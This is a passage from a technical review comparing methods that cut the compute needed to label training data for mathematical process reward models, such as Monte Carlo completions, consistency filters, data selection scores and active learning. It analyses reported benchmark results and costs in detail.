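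$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a^*\mid q, z_i)}{p(a^*\mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde a_m\mid q, z_i)}{p(\tilde a_m\mid q)}$$

When there is only one wrong answer, this score is the change in the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one. In the pen problem, suppose the step "42 ÷ 3 = 16" lowers the probability of the right answer, 20, from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises that of the wrong answer, 22, from 0.1 to 0.6. The score is log(1/3) − log 6, or about −2.9. A sound step that raises the probability of 20 from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowers that of 22 from 0.1 to 0.08 scores about +0.6.

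Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model, and average the score over four wordings of the prompt. They rescale the average to between 0 and 1 and train on it as a soft label. In one comparison, the full score gave a ProcessBench F1 of 39.5, compared with 15.5 for the right-answer part of the formula alone and 24.7 for the wrong-answer part alone.

The new method labelled 10,000 solutions in 16% of the time that Monte Carlo labelling with eight completions took, and it generated 2% as many tokens. The token figure is much lower because it leaves out text that the model only reads. In the main experiment, both methods labelled the same 80,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions, and the same 4-billion-parameter model was trained on each set of labels. ProcessBench F1 was 34.6 with the new labels and 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels. Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH500 was 48.2%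 with the new labels and 45.4% with Monte Carlo labels.

This is one of the cleaner comparisons, but the ProcessBench result depends on the training loss. With a loss that only ranks steps against one another, training on Monte Carlo labels gave a score of 37.9, and training on the new labels gave 35.6. The new labels still did better in best-of-8, at 46.2% compared with 44.0%.

The scores are noisy early in a solution, when the model is far from the answer and is mostly guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid that samples completions from the first step only. It scored 36.8 on ProcessBench and 49.4% in best-of-8. It still took 30% of the Monte Carlo time and 18% of the tokens, because completions from the first step are the longest.

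Royer and colleagues use a similar idea with a larger set of answers. They sample many solutions to each problem and sort the final answers into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$. With $s_i$ as the solution up to the end of step $i$, and $s_0$ empty, they compute

$$N_i = \max_{a\in C}\log p(a\mid q, s_i) - \max_{a\in W}\log p(a\mid q, s_i)$$

and call $N_i - N_0$ the *net information gain*. A step gets a 1 if this is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Only the strongest answer on each side counts, which is useful in programming, where a correct solution can take many forms. For mathematics, a simpler version with just the reference answer did almost as well. The gain is always measured from the bare problem, so a mistake late in a good solution can lower it and still leave it above the threshold.

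If there are $S$ answers of $L$ tokens each, the model processes about

$$R + (K+1)SL$$

tokens per solution, apart from the problem itself. For the average solution used earlier and eight answers of five tokens, that is about 1,000 tokens, compared with 22,100 tokens of completions. The advantage depends on short answers. If each answer were a 200-token program, the count would rise to about 16,000, though reading them would still be faster than generating the same amount. Royer and colleagues report 1.1 × 10⁸ tokens for their method, 8.2 × 10⁸ for OmegaPRM and 4.8 × 10⁹ for *Math-Shepherd*.

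Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.2 on ProcessBench, far above the other methods here and close to the judge-filtered 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues, which scored 75.0 in the same evaluation. How much the labels contributed is unclear, because the model trained on 1.49 million solutions and the team did not train a second one on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. They also trained an outcome model, and the two models nearly tied at picking answers, with averages of 62.3% and 62.1% over seven benchmarks. On physics problems outside the training data, the process model led 14.7% to 10.4%.

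### Comparing and combining the savings

| Method | Reported cost | Cost baseline | Test | Score | Score with Monte Carlo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaPRM | 1/75 per label | every step tested | MATH500, weighted vote of 64 | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| EpicPRM | 36% of tokens | steps in order, 48 completions each | ProcessBench | 35.5 | 26.6* |
| SCAN | 6% of inference | ordinary Monte Carlo | ProcessBench | 56.8 | 28.9* |
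| ComMCS | 80% of completions | same precision without it | MATH500, best-of-32 | 25.8% | 23.6% |
| Contrastive mutual information | 16% of time, 2% of generated tokens | eight completions per step | ProcessBench | 34.6 | 27.7 |
| Net information gain | 2% of tokens processed | *Math-Shepherd* | ProcessBench | 73.2 | 41.1* |

*Trained on the published *Math-Shepherd* data, which contain different solutions.

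Neither the compute percentages nor the scores can be ranked across rows. The percentages have different baselines, and 36% of a 48-completion search is more than 100% of an eight-completion one. The scores come from different tests, and the reward models differ in size and base model. Only the ComMCS and contrastive rows compare labels for the same solutions, with gains of 2 to 7 points. The larger gaps in the rows marked with an asterisk also reflect newer solutions, different problems and, for net information gain, a newer reward model.

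Savings multiply when they reduce different factors of the total compute. In EpicPRM's measurements, binary search leaves 55% of the tokens and adaptive sampling leaves 64% of those, which gives the 36%. Also replacing a 7-billion-parameter completer with a 1.5-billion-parameter one would in principle cut the operations to about 8% of the original. The real saving would be smaller, because a weaker completer needs more attempts to reach ten correct answers.

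Other savings overlap. Binary search and stopping at the first failure both avoid testing the steps after the error, so adding binary search to SCAN would save less than the ratio $\log_2 K/(K-1)$ implies. ComMCS needs estimates for neighbouring steps, most of which binary search skips. The two methods without completions leave no completions for the others to reduce, except in the hybrid, where adaptive sampling could still reduce the compute needed for the first step.

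Savings in tokens also don't translate directly into GPU-hours. A program that tests every step can sample all the completions at once, whereas a binary search must wait for each result before choosing which step to test next. Many solutions can still be processed in parallel, but Ding and colleagues found full tree search, where each action depends on the state of the tree, too hard to parallelize on a large scale. They went back to testing steps in order and report comparable results.

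## A few thousand filtered solutions against hundreds of thousands

All of these methods make each labelled solution cheaper. A team can also label far fewer solutions and try to make up for the smaller number with more accurate labels. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. Labelling compute grows with the number of solutions labelled.
2. More accurate labels can make up for having fewer of them.
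3. Two reward models that score the same on the usual tests are equally good.

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues make the most direct case for fewer, better labels. They trained a process reward model, Athena-PRM, on about 5,000 solutions, and it nearly matched a model trained on 300,000 solutions with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. Most of their test problems include images.

### Two completers that must agree

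*Athena*'s labels are more accurate because of a *consistency filter*, which targets completer bias. In the paper's example, the problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution correctly writes 133 as (x + y)(x − y), then wrongly factors it as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with 13 and 10 and gets a fraction. A strong one computes x = 11.5, backtracks, factors 133 as 19 × 7 and reaches the correct answer, 205. The wrong step therefore gets a hard label of 0 from the weak completer and 1 from the strong one. The two can also disagree about a correct step in a hard problem, where only the strong one succeeds.

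The filter labels every step with both completers and keeps only the steps where their hard labels agree. For the training data, the completers were the 3- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input.

To check the filter, *Athena* compared its labels with the human labels for 50 randomly chosen problems from PRM800K, using text-only completers and eight completions per step. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from the accuracies if all the completers labelled the same steps.

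| Completers | Label accuracy | Implied share of steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 78.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.4% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B | 82.3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 85.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.1% | 70% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 95.2% | 70% |

The calculation is short. Let $a_w$ and $a_s$ be the accuracies of the two completers, $a$ their accuracy where they agree, and $g$ the share of steps on which they agree. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so $a_w + a_s = 2ag + (1-g)$ and

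$$g = \frac{a_w + a_s - 1}{2a - 1}$$

For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, this gives 0.616/0.882, or about 70%.

Two completers of similar strength make mostly the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. A weak completer and a strong one are both wrong on only about 4% of steps, close to the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. This supports the team's view that weak and strong completers have different biases. Adding more completers brought no significant improvement.

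However, the filter only removes steps and doesn't correct any labels. It drops the 30% of steps on which the two completers disagree, and the strong completer was right on about 59% of those. On the steps it keeps, either completer alone would have produced the same labels.

### Does agreement favour easy steps?

Suppose the strong completer can succeed from nearly every step from which the weak one can. Then the filter keeps a positive label when even the weak completer can finish the problem, and a negative label when even the strong one can't. It drops most of what lies between. Some invented chances of success, with eight completions from each completer, show what that does to four kinds of step:

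| Step | Weak completer's chance | Strong completer's chance | Steps kept | Kept steps with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy problem | 0.5 | 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Sound, hard problem | 0.02 | 0.5 | 15% | 98% |
| Wrong, hard to repair | 0 | 0.02 | 85% | 100% |
| Wrong, easy for a strong model to repair | 0.01 | 0.3 | 13% | 42% |

So agreement probably favours easy steps, and the 94.1% comes from an easier set of steps than the 78.2% and 83.4%. Filtering is most likely to remove correct steps in hard problems and mistakes that a good model can recover from.

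Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of steps. *Athena* reports that 76% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive, 12% neutral and 12% negative. If the sample had that mix, labeling every step correct would have been 76% accurate if neutral steps counted as wrong, and 88% if they counted as correct. The single completers are therefore not clearly better than this trivial rule. On the more even mix of PRM800K steps that Xie and colleagues used, hard labels were far less accurate.

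The filter also needs a strong completer that doesn't correct mistakes too readily. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, as the strong completer, more than 98% of the steps were labeled correct. At most 2% of the steps could therefore pass the filter as errors, however good the weak completer was. This is a serious limitation now that most strong models are reasoning models, and they leave it to further research.

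### Five thousand solutions against 300,000

Besides the filter, Athena-PRM has two additions. Its training starts from the team's outcome reward model instead of the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it uses every solution that contains an error twice. The team tested the parts separately with best-of-8 on MathVista and WeMath, two sets of mathematical problems with images:

| Reward model | Starts from outcome model | Errors doubled | MathVista | WeMath |
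|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | – | – | 71.6 | 44.7 |
| Outcome model | – | – | 72.8 | 45.1 |
| Random 5,000 | no | no | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| Filtered 5,000 | no | no | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| Random 5,000 | yes | no | 73.6 | 45.4 |
| Filtered 5,000 | yes | no | 74.8 | 46.2 |
| Filtered 5,000 | yes | yes | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Monte Carlo 300,000 | yes | yes | 75.5 | 46.4 |

The filtered set beats a random set of the same size by 0.6 to 1.2 points in all four comparisons. With both additions, it scores within 0.3 points of the 300,000 solutions on MathVista and ties with them on WeMath.

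But a difference would be hard to detect in these scores. The best process model beats the outcome model by only 2.7 points on MathVista and 1.3 on WeMath. MathVista has 1,000 test problems, so 0.3 points is three problems. If two reward models get different results on a tenth of the problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point. The team averaged five runs, which reduces the noise from sampling candidates but not the noise from having only 1,000 problems.

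The table also lacks a random 5,000 with both additions, which would be the natural comparison for the 300,000. Doubling the errors added 0.4 points to the filtered set's score on MathVista. If it did the same for the random set, that model would score about 74.0. Compared with that score, using sixty times as many solutions would add about 1.5 points, and filtering would add about 1.2. By this estimate, accuracy made up for most of the missing quantity, though the extra solutions helped only a little on this test.

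Adding more filtered solutions still improved scores. With 10,000, the filtered set overtook the 300,000, and scores kept rising up to 60,000, the largest set the team tried. Anyone with the compute to label 60,000 filtered solutions would therefore have had reason to label them all.

The team trained the outcome model on solutions to about 600,000 problems, and the two best results both come from models that start from it. They describe this as pre-training on coarse labels followed by fine-tuning on precise ones. The experiment therefore tests whether a few thousand step labels are enough once a model has learned from hundreds of thousands of outcome labels. It can't show whether 5,000 filtered solutions would do as well on their own, because the team never trained on the 300,000 solutions without starting from the outcome model.

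The evidence is stronger for Athena-PRM's advantage over the outcome model. With candidates from three generators on seven visual benchmarks, Athena-PRM beat the outcome model in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 2.1 points. The gap grew with the number of candidates. With 64 solutions per problem from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Athena-PRM reached 82.4% on MathVista, while the outcome model did about as well as majority voting. Comparing the 5,000 filtered solutions with the 300,000 would therefore have been more informative at best-of-64 than at best-of-8.

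### What the GPU-hours include

The *Athena* team report a 45-fold saving in GPU-hours for labelling and a 60-fold saving for training. On eight AMD MI250 processors, labelling took 20 days for the 300,000 solutions and 10 hours for the 5,000, while training took 12 hours and 12 minutes. In GPU-hours, that is 3,840 against 80 for labelling, and 96 against 1.6 for training. (The rounded times give a labelling ratio of 48.)

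The filter increases the GPU time needed per solution, from about 46 seconds in the large set to about 58 in the filtered one. The filtered set took less compute overall only because it stopped at 5,000 solutions, and labelling a random 5,000 would have taken slightly less.

This accounting depends on what the 10 hours cover. *Athena*'s appendix gives the number of solutions in the filtered set but not the number labelled to get it. If the same 72-billion-parameter completer also labelled the 300,000, adding the 3-billion-parameter completer would bring the labelling to about 48 GPU-seconds per solution, and 80 GPU-hours would cover about 6,000 solutions. That figure is plausible if the filter drops individual steps and keeps the rest of the solution, as the paper's description suggests.

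The figures aren't plausible if the team kept only solutions on which the completers agreed at every step. If the completers agreed on each step 70% of the time, independently of the other steps, only 12% of six-step solutions would pass. The team would have needed to label about 42,500 solutions, which would take roughly 570 GPU-hours, and the saving would be about sevenfold. The figures would also be hard to reconcile if a much smaller completer had labelled the 300,000 solutions. If that completer had 7 billion parameters and took 46 GPU-seconds per solution, the 3- and 72-billion-parameter pair should take about ten times as long, and 80 GPU-hours would cover only about 600 solutions.

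The reported saving also leaves out the compute for the outcome model. If that model's training set held one solution to each of the 600,000 problems, with the same average length, one pass over it would take about 192 GPU-hours. Both process models share that step, so including it reduces the training saving from 60-fold to about 1.5-fold, and the saving on labelling and training together to about 15-fold. Including the compute for writing the outcome-labelled solutions would reduce the combined saving further. A 15-fold saving is still large, but only a team that has or can build a good outcome model can achieve it.

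### Candidates, base models and the choice of test

*Athena* also compares its model with VisualPRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from another group. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VisualPRM400K*, trained that model on about 400,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, sampling 16 completions per step.

With candidates from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Athena-PRM scored higher on all seven visual benchmarks. With candidates from InternVL2.5-8B, the results were mixed:

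| Benchmark | Majority voting | VisualPRM-8B | Athena-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 28.4 | 36.5 | 30.1 |
| MathVista | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| MathVision | 21.1 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| MathVerse | 24.7 | 35.8 | 26.1 |
| DynaMath | 13.8 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| MMMU | 57.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 |
| LogicVista | 40.2 | 43.8 | 44.4 |

VisualPRM-8B scores higher on three of the seven benchmarks, including MathVerse by 9.7 points and WeMath by 6.4. Athena-PRM scores higher on the other four, three of them by less than a point. On average, VisualPRM-8B is two points ahead.

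The 9.7 points overstate the difference between the reward models, because Wang and colleagues copied VisualPRM-8B's scores from its developers but sampled their own candidates for Athena-PRM. The earlier version of *VisualPRM* (2025) reports that majority voting over InternVL2.5-8B's solutions scores 30.5% on MathVerse, compared with 24.7% on Wang and colleagues' candidates. Measured against majority voting on the same candidates, VisualPRM-8B gains 5.3 points and Athena-PRM gains 1.4. VisualPRM-8B, trained on the large Monte Carlo set, therefore still leads on this benchmark, by about four points. The same mismatch could favor Athena-PRM on Qwen's candidates, where VisualPRM-8B's copied scores are below the new majority-voting scores on four benchmarks.

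Two models can also nearly tie in best-of-8 but differ widely in how well they find errors, as Zhang and colleagues' two 72-billion-parameter models did. *Athena* doesn't report an error-finding score for the model trained on 300,000 solutions, so its near-tie is evidence only about how well the models pick answers.

They did test Athena-PRM itself on VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 visual solutions with 26,950 human step labels. The reward model classifies each step as correct or incorrect, and random guessing gets an F1 of 50. Athena-PRM scored 65.9 and VisualPRM-8B scored 62.0. Athena-PRM was ahead on three of the benchmark's five sources. VisualPRM-8B was slightly ahead on the other two, MathVision and MathVerse, which supply 60% of the solutions.

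Later experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the filter doesn't explain the lead. They trained two models on a newer version of the VisualPRM data, with ordinary hard labels and no filter. The models scored 65.1 and 65.6, and the higher-scoring one used the same base model as Athena-PRM. So on error-finding too, 5,000 filtered solutions on top of a large outcome model roughly match several hundred thousand unfiltered ones. This is probably the best support for the offset argument outside best-of-8, although it compares two teams' training methods as well as their data. Small sets can also produce higher scores, since *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reached 69.2 with a model that writes out its reasoning.

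### Why most of a large set adds little

If 5,000 solutions can roughly match hundreds of thousands, much of the data in the large sets may be unnecessary for training a reward model. Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) examined this using a version of VisualPRM400K with 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million labelled steps. Only 3.6% of the steps have a hard label of 0, and only 7.7% of the solutions contain both correct and incorrect steps.

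Nearly all the remaining solutions must have every step labeled correct. This is partly because the generator solved most of the problems, but lenient labels may also contribute, since one success in 16 is enough to mark a step as correct. Human annotators marked 29% of the steps in VisualProcessBench as incorrect, though its solutions come from other models.

The number of solutions in a training set is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it about errors. In *Athena*'s filtered set, 21% of the steps are incorrect. If its 5,000 solutions are about as long as those in VisualPRM400K, they contain roughly 5,900 labelled errors, slightly more than 28,000 solutions drawn at random from VisualPRM400K.

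Li and colleagues first discarded solutions at random. InternVL2.5-8B trained on 5% of the solutions reached an F1 of 63.3 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 65.1 for the full set and 52.3 before training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed more data, reaching 53.5 with 5% of the solutions and 64.4 with 25%, compared with 65.6 for the full set.

They then looked for a better way to choose. Let $f$ be the fraction of a solution's steps with a hard label of 1, and $g$ the average soft label of those steps. Their *Balanced-Information Score* is

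$$\text{BIS} = \left(f(1-f) + \alpha\right) g$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. If no step has a hard label of 1, $g$ is set to 1. The term $f(1-f)$ is largest when half the steps are correct and zero when the labels are all the same. The factor $g$ lowers the score of solutions whose positive labels depend on a few lucky completions.

The labelled pen solution has hard labels 1, 1, 0, 0 and soft labels of 2/3 and 1 on its first two steps, so its score is (0.25 + 0.05) × 0.83 = 0.25. A flawless solution where every completion succeeds scores 0.05. A solution with the same hard labels as the pen solution, but only one success in 16 at each of its two positive steps, scores 0.019, less than the flawless one.

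The researchers ranked the solutions within each of the dataset's 38 sources and kept the top fraction. These are the F1 scores on VisualProcessBench:

| Solutions kept | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, by score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
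| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

The best-scoring 10% matched the full set with InternVL2.5-8B, while matching it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 25%. The curves are uneven, so differences of half a point don't mean much, but the best-scoring subsets clearly beat random ones at small sizes.

A 10% subset has more than enough room for all of the dataset's roughly 43,000 mixed solutions. Larger subsets may bring so little extra benefit because most of the solutions left for the ranking to add have no labelled errors.

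The researchers also tested the two parts of the score with InternVL2.5-8B, keeping 25% of the solutions each time. Favouring mixed solutions alone gave 64.7, and the full score gave 65.5. Choosing only by $g$, the reliability of the positive labels, gave 62.8, below the 63.4 from a random subset. This is a problem for the premise that accuracy can replace quantity. The most reliable labels tend to belong to easy solutions with no mistakes, from which a model learns little about errors. A consistency filter could run into the same problem if it discards too many of the difficult steps.

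### The noise argument

Li and colleagues explain the redundancy with a simplified model of training. They treat the reward model as a logistic regression that learns from noisy labels, and compare it with an ideal model that knows the true chance that each step is correct. After $U$ updates on $n$ labelled steps, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the ideal model by at most about

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{U}}$$

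where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first term comes from having limited data, and the second from noisy updates. Label noise makes $b$ larger. With 3.17 million steps, the researchers argue, the first term is already small. Keeping a quarter of the data and training on it four times doubles that term and leaves the other unchanged, so little is lost.

The results roughly fit this explanation. When the researchers trained on a random quarter of the data for as many updates as the full set, the gap was moderate, though the smaller set began to overfit. The explanation is weaker for the single-pass training behind the table above, where a quarter of the data also means a quarter of the updates, so the whole bound doubles. The researchers argue that the bound is already so low that doubling it hardly matters. But they don't measure $a$ or $b$, so this is more an interpretation of the results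 than a prediction.

The same model motivates the two parts of the score. Let $v$ be the ideal model's probability that a step is correct. The expected squared size of the update from that step is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is largest for uncertain steps. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are flipped at random, it becomes proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,v(1-v) + \eta$$

For a step that is almost certainly correct, with $v = 0.95$, flipping 10% of the labels raises the expected squared size of the update from 0.048 to 0.129. Most of the larger update is noise. Since $v$ is unknown, the researchers use the mix of labels in a solution as a proxy for uncertainty and the soft labels to judge how noisy the labels are.

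For the soft labels, they calculate how likely a positive step is to have a low true chance of success. If "low" means below 0.2 and all chances are equally likely beforehand, a step with one success in 16 has an 88% probability of having a low chance, and a step with eight successes has a 0.3% probability. But sound steps in hard problems can also have low chances of success, so the score reflects some of the completer's bias. That may be tolerable in a method that only ranks solutions without changing their labels.

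### Labels kept and labels paid for

The Balanced-Information Score uses a soft label for every step of every solution, so a team has to sample completions for the whole dataset before calculating the score. For VisualPRM400K, that means 16 completions for each of 3.17 million steps, or about 51 million completions. Discarding 90% of the solutions afterwards doesn't reduce the compute used for labelling.

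Using the 10% subset shortens training from 1,100 updates to 110. Li and colleagues put the saving at 95.5%, because the model trained on the subset matched the one trained on the full set after 50 updates. This is a real benefit for a team that downloads VisualPRM400K, which is already labeled.

A team that makes its own labels saves little compute by training on fewer solutions. As before, one unit is the compute for writing one solution. If the models are the same size and prefixes are cached, 16 completions for each of 5.6 steps take about 45 units, and one training pass takes 3. Including the unit for writing the solution, the total is 49 units for each solution in the full set. Training on only a tenth of the set lowers this total to about 46, a saving of less than 6%.

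A random subset saves on both, because the team can choose it before sampling any completions. A random quarter of VisualPRM400K needs about 13 million completions instead of 51 million. On VisualProcessBench, it costs 1.8 points of F1 with InternVL2.5-8B and 1.1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the InternVL-based reward models picked from 16 candidates per problem, the loss all but vanished:

| Training set | MM-K12 | OlympiadBench | MathVerse | MathVista |
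|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 39.0 | 12.0 | 39.4 | 57.5 |
| Random quarter | 39.4 | 11.3 | 39.4 | 58.2 |
| Best-scoring quarter | 41.0 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 59.0 |

The random quarter equals or beats the full set on three of the four benchmarks, although it is worse at judging steps. A near-tie in best-of-N is therefore weak evidence that careful selection has replaced a large dataset, since a random quarter can produce the same tie. The best-scoring quarter does better than both, but selecting it requires all 51 million completions. To beat random selection and also save completions, a team has to choose which solutions to label before labelling them, as Duan and colleagues do.

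## Human and model-judge labels against larger Monte Carlo sets

Labels from people and model judges don't have completer bias, but they have their own errors. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a smaller set of such labels can beat a larger Monte Carlo set. They trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four datasets and compared the results.

### Four datasets, one base model

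Two of the datasets contain the same 860,000 solutions. One has Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step, and the other has labels from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The remaining datasets are the public *Math-Shepherd* data and the human-labelled PRM800K, in which the team counts 264,000 samples after removing overlap with the test problems.

| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
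|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| None (majority voting) | – | – | 66.2% |

On ProcessBench, the smallest dataset wins by ten points. The judge's labels beat Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions by 6.4 points, and that is the cleanest comparison in the table, because nothing but the labels differs. The results for each part of ProcessBench show where the Monte Carlo labels fail:

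| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH the model trained on them rejected almost half of the correct solutions and located only 12% of the errors. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions and located 22% of the errors. PRM800K produced the best scores on both Olympiad sets, even though it contains only MATH problems.

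Adding more Monte Carlo labels didn't close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 3 million solutions with Monte Carlo labels, they got an F1 of 40.2, only 0.1 points higher than with 860,000. Their data gave better results than the *Math-Shepherd* data, from which they infer that larger datasets still help. But the small gain from 860,000 to 3 million solutions suggests that the improvement over *Math-Shepherd* came from newer completers and solutions.

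### Why best-of-8 reverses the order

In best-of-8, all four models score below majority voting, and only 1.6 points separate the best from the worst. The three trained on the human, judge and 860,000-solution Monte Carlo datasets rank in the reverse of their ProcessBench order.

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-8 tests favor reward models that overlook wrong steps, because the tests credit them for picking solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They took solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the generator in their best-of-8 test, and checked the steps by hand. The share with a wrong step was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

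On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, averaged over the four parts, the detection rate was 38.2% with human labels, 26.2% with the judge's labels and 22.2% with the team's Monte Carlo labels. That fits the explanation. But the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* detected only 3.8%. Such leniency should have helped it most in best-of-8, yet it came last there too, because leniency helps only a model that can already tell right answers from wrong ones.

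The other suggested cause, that some process models tend to score the final step lowest, doesn't explain the order here. The model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K did this in 26.8% of solutions, compared with 9.8% for the model trained on *Math-Shepherd*.

How the researchers combine the step scores matters more. The main comparison multiplies them, but the team also tried the lowest score and the last one:

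| Labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| Model judge | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |

When solutions are scored by their lowest step score, the human and judge labels do best and the large Monte Carlo set does worst. When the last step score is used instead, the large Monte Carlo set does best and is the only one to beat majority voting. These results support the team's advice to use only the last score for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels.

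None of these gaps is large. About 70% of the one-point lead of Monte Carlo over human labels in the main comparison comes from Minerva Math, a benchmark of university-level science problems. The scores there were 41.9% with Monte Carlo labels and 37.1% with human labels. When a 72-billion-parameter model generated the candidates, PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* produced almost identical results, 69.4% and 69.5%, although their ProcessBench scores differ by a factor of two. Best-of-8 results alone would therefore give a team little reason to pay for human labels.

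### The consensus filter

Zhang and colleagues' *consensus filter* keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge put the first error at the same step or both find no error. In the pen problem, all three completions from step 3 fail and a competent judge also marks step 3 as the first error, so the filter keeps the solution. If one completion had redone the division correctly, the Monte Carlo labels would have put the first error at step 4, and the filter would have dropped the solution.

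Agreement between the two methods is good evidence because they usually go wrong for different reasons. A flawed solution also has several steps where the error could be wrongly placed, so the methods will seldom pick the same wrong step by chance. They are most likely to share a mistake when a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, because completions from that step often succeed and the judge may overlook it. On ProcessBench, this judge located only 37% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so many such solutions probably pass the filter.

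The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions, or 40%. Training on those gave a ProcessBench F1 of 46.3, compared with 46.5 for the judge's labels on all 860,000 and 40.1 for the Monte Carlo labels. In best-of-8, the filtered set scored 65.7%, between the scores of the other two.

The paper presents this as data efficiency. The filter does shorten training, but it doesn't reduce the labelling, because it needs both kinds of label for every solution, including the 60% it discards. The judge's labels alone did just as well, so in this experiment the team could have skipped the completions, which by Duan and colleagues' estimate account for more than nine-tenths of the labelling tokens.

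The filter helped far more on the pool of 3 million solutions, of which it kept 1.5 million. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5 and best-of-8 accuracy reached 67.2%, one point above majority voting. The team doesn't report results for the judge's labels alone on this pool, so the completions may have contributed more here.

The results from the two filtered sets don't fit well with the idea that fewer, more accurate labels can replace a larger set. Scores barely changed when the unfiltered data grew from 860,000 to 3 million solutions, but they rose by 20 points when the filtered data grew from 350,000 to 1.5 million. Some of that gain may come from the solutions themselves, since an older generation of Qwen models wrote those in the smaller pool. But accurate labels seem to have made a large dataset worth having.

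### Choosing solutions before labelling them

*Active learning* uses a partly trained model to choose which examples to label, whereas a filter discards labels that have already been made. Lightman and colleagues tried active learning in 2023, using their largest process model in place of human labellers. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team then built each new training set from the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers (80%) and the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions (20%).

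They estimated that a label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 random ones, based on the slopes of lines fitted to the results. The advantage seemed to shrink when they selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, perhaps because that left too little variety to choose from. Retraining the selector as labels came in made the process unstable and brought no improvement, for reasons they couldn't find.

The selector needs many solutions to choose from. The compute used to generate them matters little when people do the labelling, but it does matter when a model judge does. On Duan and colleagues' averages, writing a solution takes 625 tokens and judging it takes 1,920, so generating and labelling 2.6 random solutions takes about 6,600 tokens. Labelling one selected solution gives the same benefit and takes about 5,000 tokens in total if the selector keeps one solution in five, but about 8,200 if it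 keeps one in ten.

Duan and colleagues built a method around this idea, called ActPRM, that keeps a much larger share. Their reward model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with many small output layers, or *heads*, each of which gives its own probability that a step is correct. The heads start from different random values, and a penalty discourages them from moving far from those values, so that they don't all converge on the same answer. The benefit of adding heads levelled off at about 32. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of the heads' scores for step $i$ and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. Training then goes through the solutions in batches:

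1. The heads score every step of every solution in the batch.
2. The program finds the first step where $\mu_i$ is below 0.5, the model's own guess at the first error.
3. It marks the solution as uncertain if any step up to that point satisfies

$$\max(\mu_i,\ 1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_i > 0.005$$

4. QwQ-32B, the judge, labels only the uncertain solutions.
5. The reward model trains on those labels and moves on to the next batch.

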